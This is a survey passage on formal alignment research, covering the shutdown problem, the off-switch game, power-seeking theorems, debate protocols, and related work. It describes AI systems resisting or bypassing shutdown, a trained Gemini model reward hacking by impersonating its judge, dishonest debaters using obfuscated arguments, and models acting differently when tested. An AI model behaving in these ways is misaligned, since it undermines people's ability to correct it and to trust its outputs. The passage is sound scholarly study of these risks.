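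Philosophers have since taken up the problem. In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that an agent satisfying six conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to get if the button isn't pressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of influencing the button, not how it did so. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that a preference can depend on a request. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far make agents perform considerably worse.

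### Prices for unproved statements

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory of logical induction, which concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But a computer that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give a 10 percent probability to its being a 7, even though the digit is fixed. Garrabrant and colleagues treated such probabilities as prices for tickets that pay one dollar if a statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing 7s at 50 cents, for example, a trader could profit without limit by selling tickets on digit after digit. Garrabrant and colleagues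 proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also proved that any logical inductor will eventually have consistent beliefs, and will learn patterns like the frequency of 7s long before it can check the individual cases.

Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on real problems. It is an answer to a question philosophers and logicians had struggled with, but no widely used AI system is based on it.

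### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI (2024) reports moving its main effort in 2017 from agent foundations to new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed," in the sense that he and MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He was judging the newer research, not agent foundations. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it.

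In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It had become more pessimistic about anyone finding technical solutions in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In a later update, MIRI said it had changed priorities mainly because alignment research there and elsewhere had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster." One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the change, and thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. Thiergart wanted MIRI to draw on agent foundations for theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards.

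MIRI's change of course is limited evidence against this kind of theory. MIRI attributed the change to a lack of time, and the effort was small, with MIRI's whole budget between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. But MIRI had strong reasons to want the research to succeed, and after a decade it had no method it could recommend to developers.

In 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI used to fund, works on a related program. It includes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where the learner's hypotheses may all be false. Kosoy credits MIRI with important progress but thinks it engaged too little with earlier research, including learning theory.

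### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach to the shutdown problem, using a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. This makes it an assistance game, in which a machine has to learn a person's goals while helping to achieve them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

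Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its planned action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch working, because the human will use it only when the action would do harm.

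Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is less than 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$ of at least one half, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10p - 10e$. It waits only if $e < 1-p$. In other words, it defers only to a human who makes mistakes less often than it expects its own plan to be wrong.

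Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the first result for any belief the robot might have. With a perfectly rational human, it never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a human who errs, they assumed that the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

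$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot}).$$

The first term is large when the robot is unsure whether the action is good and the human's decision depends strongly on whether it is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if it were switched off at random. Sometimes the robot should not defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler can reach the switch.

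A designer might want to make the robot more doubtful than the evidence warrants, but the robot may then wait for the human when it would do better to act. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10. If the robot's plans are good 99 percent of the time and the human misjudges them 20 percent of the time, acting is worth 9.8 on average and waiting for the human's decision is worth only 7.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

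### When the robot's prior is wrong

The argument depends on the robot's uncertainty being well founded. Suppose its plan is harmful, but the designers gave it a prior that makes it 99 percent sure the plan is good. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, the robot values waiting at 9.4 and acting at 9.8, so it bypasses the switch, even though the human would have stopped it 19 times out of 20.

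Soares and colleagues had raised this problem before the off-switch paper appeared. They imagined an agent that is designed to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It could learn which drug people respond to, but no evidence would lead it to question the goal.

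More learning doesn't necessarily help. As the robot in the example goes from 60 to 99 percent confident, the human error rate it will tolerate falls from 40 to 1 percent. This is desirable if its confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a bad prior, people lose the ability to switch the robot off when they most need it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such errors to later work, and in 2018 Ryan Carey showed that these errors can lead this kind of agent to ignore shutdown commands.

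Others extended the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a MIRI-affiliated workshop, covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that deference weakens if the robot is overconfident or the human is irrational, and cites a 2017 result that a robot with a good model of people's preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. Andrew Garber and colleagues found that even when the human is rational, if the human and the robot can each see things the other can't, the best joint strategy may have the robot sometimes bypass the switch.

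The framework has also produced a working system. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the video game Minecraft to infer what a player is trying to build from an enormous number of possibilities. People who used it needed fewer actions to finish. The result shows that assistance games can be solved on a much larger scale than the toy examples. The study tested how helpful the assistant is, but not whether it lets people switch it off.

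Developers also train language models on human judgments, usually by fitting a single reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then training the language model to score well on it. The trained model keeps no explicit probabilities over what its user might want. A developer could build a system that does, so this theory's assumptions are easier to satisfy than those of the corrigibility paper. The hard part would be writing down a prior over human preferences that is sure to include the right ones. Nobody knows how to do that, whereas a cryptographer can generate random keys as a theorem requires.

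### Why most reward functions favor staying on

Researchers had long argued informally that agents with very different goals would all avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't pursue its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. The theorem covers agents that move among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

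They defined the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there,

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V_R^*$ is the most reward an optimal policy can collect, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has power 1/2. If the agent can stay put or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers.

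The theorem compares two actions where the options after the first include a relabeled copy of all the options after the second. Given some conditions on how the agent can reach these states, at least as many rearrangements of a reward function's values among the states favor the first action over the second as the reverse. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favors the second action with its own rearrangement that favors the first, by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

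Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown is best in only six of them. With 1,000 possible final states, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,000 arrangements.

A move that leads to more power can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but with random rewards the first move is optimal only a third of the time, because it is usually a detour.

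### From rearranged rewards to trained models

Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal, that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality and requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to others. This covers many more kinds of decision-making, but the argument still relies on counting settings and doesn't establish which ones training is likely to produce.

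Like Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, this argument weights every possibility equally. Most rearrangements of a reward function may favor avoiding shutdown, but training produces a small and unusual sample of goals. These goals might favor avoiding shutdown either more or less than the average rearrangement does.

Thorstad (2026) illustrates this objection with an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone who helps an old woman across the street might prefer to rob her if their values were rearranged. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements favor harm, but this does not make the helper likely to harm her.

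Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favor entering it. One could reject this example by assuming that real goals concern the outside world, which an agent counting sheep can't affect. That assumption seems right, but much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to need so few assumptions about goals.

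*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the original idea, but finds that it predicts more about AI systems that have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Turner later became one of the strongest critics of how people used these theorems. In the usual training methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network's weights, and Turner argues that it need not become the trained network's goal. Describing a trained model as an optimal policy for its reward function therefore assumes too much. Turner has called both papers irrelevant counting arguments and regrets spending thousands of hours on them, but still admires the mathematics and considers the second paper more applicable to real systems.

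Thorstad recounts that in recent tests, some leading models avoided shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions usually reduced or eliminated the behavior. The theorem would have been just as true if every model had shut down at once, so these results don't count as a success for it. It also has no term for the clarity of instructions, which made a large difference. The older informal argument deserves some credit, because its proponents expected capable systems to resist a shutdown that would interrupt a task. The theorem shares that conclusion, but under the scoring scheme it made no prediction about these models.

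### Theory meant to remove confusion

Defenders of this research can reply that it was never meant to guide engineering directly. Soares and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to attach their shutdown buttons to real agents, and that the eventual framework for corrigibility would probably look nothing like theirs. They wanted a simple model for understanding the problem. A reader commenting on MIRI's strategy update compared the state of alignment to physics before special relativity, when researchers spent decades looking for the ether because they had the wrong concepts. The reader argued that progress in such a period can look impossible until someone finds better concepts. Some people also believe that alignment can't succeed without theory of this kind, but the defense doesn't depend on that.

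Formal work can be useful for the questions and distinctions it gives other researchers. The maximal update parameterization began with a question that engineers had not been asking. The corrigibility paper gave other researchers a precise problem, and its distinction between an agent that can't resist correction and one that has no reason to resist is useful even to people who don't work with utility functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the idea of a robot uncertain about its objective partly by asking what the paper's agents lacked. Logical induction has had less influence outside its own field. The power-seeking theorems are harder to defend on these grounds, since Turner thinks they added to confusion by encouraging people to treat reward as a trained model's goal.

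Defending a theory as a way to clarify ideas can excuse almost any result. A theory meant for engineers has visibly failed if they ignore it, but supporters of a theory meant to clarify can always say that the benefits are still to come. Sophisticated mathematics doesn't show that a theory is right, since ether physics had it too. A fairer test is whether the program leads people outside it to predict or build something different. The off-switch game has the best chance of passing, because it implies that systems will defer more when they are less sure what people want. Researchers could test this on trained models without first settling whether those models maximize anything.

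## Alignment programs that seek guarantees

Other formal programs try to guarantee that an AI system gives true answers or stays within agreed limits. They need less theory about what an agent is, but their guarantees still depend on assumptions about people, the world or the training data.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to judge answers they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

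"AI Safety via Debate" proves a theorem in which an algorithm that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge that hears only one side can settle questions in NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof that is easy to check.

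Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge never has to count the primes, but Bob has to know at every step which half has a wrong count.

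Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Arguments with flaws nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They fixed several problems. For example, they kept dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the flaw.

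Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to identify which one. If the judge checks a small piece of the argument, that piece will almost always be correct, as it would be in an honest argument.

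Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, but they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They concluded that people can trust the outcome only if the honest debater has enough computing power to verify it, and called their earlier hopes for debate too optimistic.

The 2018 debate theorem is still correct, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Irving and others had pointed out years before the trials that real debaters might not manage this. The trials showed that the problem arises easily in ordinary language, which no one could have learned from the proof. This is the clearest case among the formal alignment programs of an experiment correcting a theorem's idealization.

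### Repairing the theorem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People need to make only a fixed number of judgments, however long the computation is. Someone overseeing an AI that drafts contracts, for example, might read a few disputed sentences instead of the whole contract. The main limitation is that the debater must be able to write out its complete reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time, which an expert who recognizes the right answer from experience often can't do.

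In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to debates that examine only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

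Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Alice gets almost no reward, because she can't point to a real mistake in Bob's probabilities.

Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument, so Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. If a claim depends on a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho = 4$. If a claim needs all of its 99 steps to be correct, a single error defeats it, so $\rho = 99$.

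The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's average payoff. With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest Alice with a stable argument and answers to all the subclaims can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$. Only the lower bound assumes stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim, but it doesn't help Alice win with false ones.

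Bob may need a very large amount of computation. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, the guaranteed honest payoff is only 1/4,096, so $\eta$ must be smaller than that. The proof's limit on the size of Bob's computation includes the factor $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is at least 18 quadrillion. A trained model might do well with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three researchers found and corrected.

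Those three and Brown-Cohen then produced a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to examine. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of the 66 are false claims, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one at random, without knowing where the flaw is. The guarantee now holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

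With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 1,024 debates on average. Checking everything would mean examining $99^5$ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions without assuming anything about how those answers are related. Random sampling therefore does not reduce the checking needed for an argument in which every step is essential. This negative result is more useful than the old hardness theorems for neural networks because it applies to each individual problem and identifies the assumption that researchers would have to change.

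Theorists have also studied the judge's workload and whether debate needs two debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that for any question a circuit with a million gates can answer, a judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits of the debate. This doesn't make flaws easier for the debaters to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover for some computations that rely on human judgment.

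### Debates between language models

Early experiments mostly hid information from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. They tested whether the judge could pick the right one of two answers, and how much the debate improved its accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not hide information from the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their judges evaluated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and the debaters were more capable or better informed than the judges. The table gives accuracy in percent.

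| Judge | Before or without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, story hidden (Khan) | 60 | 88 |
| Language models, story hidden (Khan) | 48 | 76 |
| Humans, nothing hidden (Carro) | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, nothing hidden (Carro) | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, nothing hidden (Carro) | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Carro's human judges ended up only a little more accurate than guessing between two answers, which is right half the time. They had started below 50 percent because the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. A single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help them. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 percent accuracy. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance.

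Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on coding and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairings, using a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and made no difference on the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it.

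In these tests, one critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. That fits poorly with a theory whose power comes from long chains of argument, although the problems may have been too small to need them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has advisers cooperate instead of compete, narrowing their disagreement to a point the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average.

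The original proposal was to train models with debate, which is a harder test because training rewards any trick that fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic to debate it, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy peaked early at 72.6 percent, then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 percent.

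Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favored long criticism. They think debate training will lead to tricks like this unless designers restrict the players. The theorems assume that the judge is reliable on the final, simple question, but this judge was biased. A round of rebuttal did help when they made the judge much weaker.

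Debate has therefore guided experiments. Li and colleagues note that developers have used a similar method, with critiques of critiques, to train models at large scale on mathematical proofs. But these experiments use much simpler protocols than the repaired ones, so their results are not yet evidence for or against the newer theorems.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, set out in 2018, starts from agents that learn by acting. Its central quantity is regret, the reward the best policy for the agent's actual environment would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this difference. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, for example, the average loss per step is about 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. For an agent rewarded according to what its user really wants,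 such a bound would be a kind of alignment guarantee.

Most regret bounds assume that mistakes are reversible. If one of two doors leads to a fatal trap and nothing distinguishes them, no agent can safely learn which one by trying them. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound for environments with traps by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an adviser who avoids the traps. The proof covers only small, fully specified problems.

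Another common assumption is that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The real world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could store, and ordinary Bayesian learning can then fail badly. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day by running a machine that breaks down one day in 1,000, at a cost of 10,000 points. Running it loses 9 points a day on average. The agent has two hypotheses:

- The first correctly predicts rain on 70 percent of days, but puts the daily chance of a breakdown at one in a million.
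- The second has the right chance of a breakdown, but predicts rain on 50 percent of days.

About one breakdown occurs in 1,000 days, and it multiplies the odds in favor of the second hypothesis by 1,000. But the weather on those days multiplies the odds in favor of the first by more than $10^{35}$. The agent becomes almost certain of the first hypothesis and keeps running the machine, however many breakdowns it sees. Bayesian learning finds the hypothesis that predicts best overall, and that hypothesis may be wrong about the rare events that matter most.

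Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis might contain every distribution in which the machine breaks down one day in 1,000, whatever the weather. It can be exactly true even if the agent has no good theory of the weather. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, so it leaves the machine off. A regret bound then compares the agent with the best result that anyone who knew only this hypothesis could guarantee. This is a weaker guarantee than the usual one, and it is of little use if the true hypotheses are too vague to ensure a good result.

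Kosoy argues for starting with theory because experimental results from current systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, and without a theory nobody can tell which will. Kosoy also wants experiments designed to test theoretical ideas. In 2024 and 2025 Kosoy and Appel proved regret bounds for repeated decisions in which each choice has a set of possible outcome distributions. These results connect the program to mainstream learning theory, but they concern idealized problems, and no widely used AI system is based on them. The agenda has no experimental test comparable to the debate trials.

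### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described a family of approaches they called Guaranteed Safe AI. Each approach has a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also give a limit on the probability of harm. There is no single main theorem, because each system would need its own.

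Software engineers already use proofs like this. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, by feeding them random programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, but in six processor-years of testing they found no wrong translations in the formally verified part of a compiler called CompCert. They did find errors elsewhere in CompCert, including one that arose because its formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number.

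The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that this kind of gap will be much larger for the outside world. A proof can establish what follows from a world model, but the model itself has to be checked by observation. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most 0.1 percent if the model is right, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model has missed something important. The overall limit is then about 5.1 percent, nearly all of it due to possible errors in the model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that models of living things and societies will stay too incomplete to support strong guarantees.

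Supporters reply that a world model needn't be complete if it includes a range of possibilities wherever the facts are uncertain. Dalrymple has suggested using sets of distributions like Kosoy's for this. They add that the system can watch for events the model rules out and switch to a simple backup when one occurs. These replies are most convincing for narrow uses such as running a power grid, where engineers already have good models. They are much weaker for a general assistant with millions of users, because nobody has a model of how people will respond to what it writes.

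The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million to develop this approach through Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple led. The original plan included £18 million for a new organization that would build the AI systems themselves. In 2025 the program dropped that part and concentrated on mathematical tools for specifying and checking systems, partly because general-purpose models were improving quickly.

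### Treating requirements as data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply learning theory to alignment more directly. They start from the problem that a self-driving system trained to imitate people can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving slightly better while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. They therefore replace the single training objective with many requirements, each consisting of a way to measure loss, a source of examples, and a maximum acceptable loss.

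The Aligned-PAC framework draws requirements from a probability distribution, just as ordinary PAC learning draws examples. The goal is a model that rarely violates a randomly drawn requirement. Doing extra well on one requirement can't make up for failing another.

Their first theorem concerns a finished model. Score each requirement by the squared amount by which the loss exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The misalignment gap is the average score over all requirements minus the average over those used in training. To estimate it to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

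$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

new requirements and the same number from training, with $\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$ new examples of each. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 3,506 new requirements and 70,120 examples. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, as for an ordinary test set, plus a correction for measuring each requirement with only ten examples.

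An accuracy of 0.1 allows a model to exceed limits by well over 0.1, because the scores are squared. A model that exceeds every limit by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an average score of only 0.09. Another of their theorems is more useful here and needs only 2,100 examples. If a model passes tests on 60 random requirements with 35 examples each, then with 95 percent confidence it exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most a tenth of all requirements.

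The paper also gives a training method that applies boosting to requirements instead of examples and picks one of the trained models at random for each use. The method provably satisfies all the training requirements if some model could satisfy every requirement with room to spare and each round of training succeeds. For 1,000 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the theorem calls for about 31,700 rounds, each of which trains a model. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the paper has no experiments.

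Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements will carry over to new ones. This is the usual problem of generalization, applied to requirements instead of examples, and they acknowledge that existing measures of complexity often give loose bounds for neural networks even for examples. They also do not explain how to choose a distribution of requirements that captures what people want. They suggest that an AI could generate the requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model it is testing. The guarantee also fails if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

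### Why language models hallucinate

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues used learning theory to explain a specific failure, language models' habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. They related generating statements to the easier task of telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any language model can do the second task by accepting a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose the test set is half valid statements, drawn as in the training data, and half errors chosen at random. If the resulting classifier is wrong on a share $c$ of them, the share of errors among the statements the model generates is at least

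$$2c-\frac{V}{E}-\delta,$$

where $V$ and $E$ are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and $\delta$ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. The proof sets the threshold for acceptance at $1/E$. If the classifier accepts a fifth of all errors, each has a probability above $1/E$, so the model generates errors at least a fifth of the time. Valid statements that the classifier rejects get little probability from the model. A calibrated model must still give low-probability statements as a group about as much weight as the training data does, so most of that weight goes to errors.

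Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a calibrated model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen exactly once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one not yet seen.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. That is reasonable for a model that has only learned to predict text, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that further training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a finished assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know."

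"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess after post-training because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. It proposes telling models in advance that they will lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model is more than $t$ confident. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on a test of factual questions. The first was right 24 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent. The second was right 22 percent of the time and wrong 26 percent, and declined to answer about half the questions.

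Some evaluations have since moved in this direction. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a test that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, and it later added the test to its main index of model quality. Benchmarks that reward only right answers remain common. It is unclear how much the theorem contributed to the change, since school examiners penalized wrong guesses long before language models existed.

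## Alignment programs that seek to explain trained networks

Some alignment programs try to explain a network's behavior from its weights, whereas debate and requirement testing evaluate the network by its answers. A good enough explanation could show how a model would act in situations no test has covered. So far, researchers can explain random networks and trained networks with a few dozen weights, and they can estimate a number that summarizes a language model's complexity.

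### From hidden knowledge to explanations

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, and the first major problem it worked on was eliciting latent knowledge. For example, an AI might guard a diamond by choosing actions after which it predicts that the cameras will show the diamond in place. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens would also pass this test. The AI's internal calculations may distinguish the real diamond from the photograph, and the problem is to get the AI to report which one the camera is showing. Rewarding answers that people judge correct isn't enough, because an AI that reports what people would believe scores as well as an honest one.

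ARC later hoped to find an explanation of why the cameras normally show the diamond, and to raise an alarm if they ever showed it for a different reason. The explanation can be heuristic, meaning that one first assumes things are independent, then adds structure where that gives the wrong answer. For example, about one number in 21 near a billion is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 430. The actual share is higher, about one in 325, because of facts about small divisors, such as that $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is.

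Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) that nobody has managed to turn the alarm idea into a well-defined conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside in favor of a goal that is easier to check.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a slow program that can check whether a model's output is catastrophic. Developers want to know how often the model produces such outputs so they can train it to produce fewer. If one input in a million leads to a catastrophic output, 10,000 random tests have a 99 percent chance of finding none.

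Knowing the network's structure could help developers estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each holds on one input in a million, and the structure makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Developers could estimate it by measuring each condition separately, which takes a few million tests instead of the billion billion or so needed to see all three at once.

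The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for estimating a network's average output, the network's structure is always at least as useful as samples of its output. Averaging the output over $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of $V/N$, where $V$ is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time when given the weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights.

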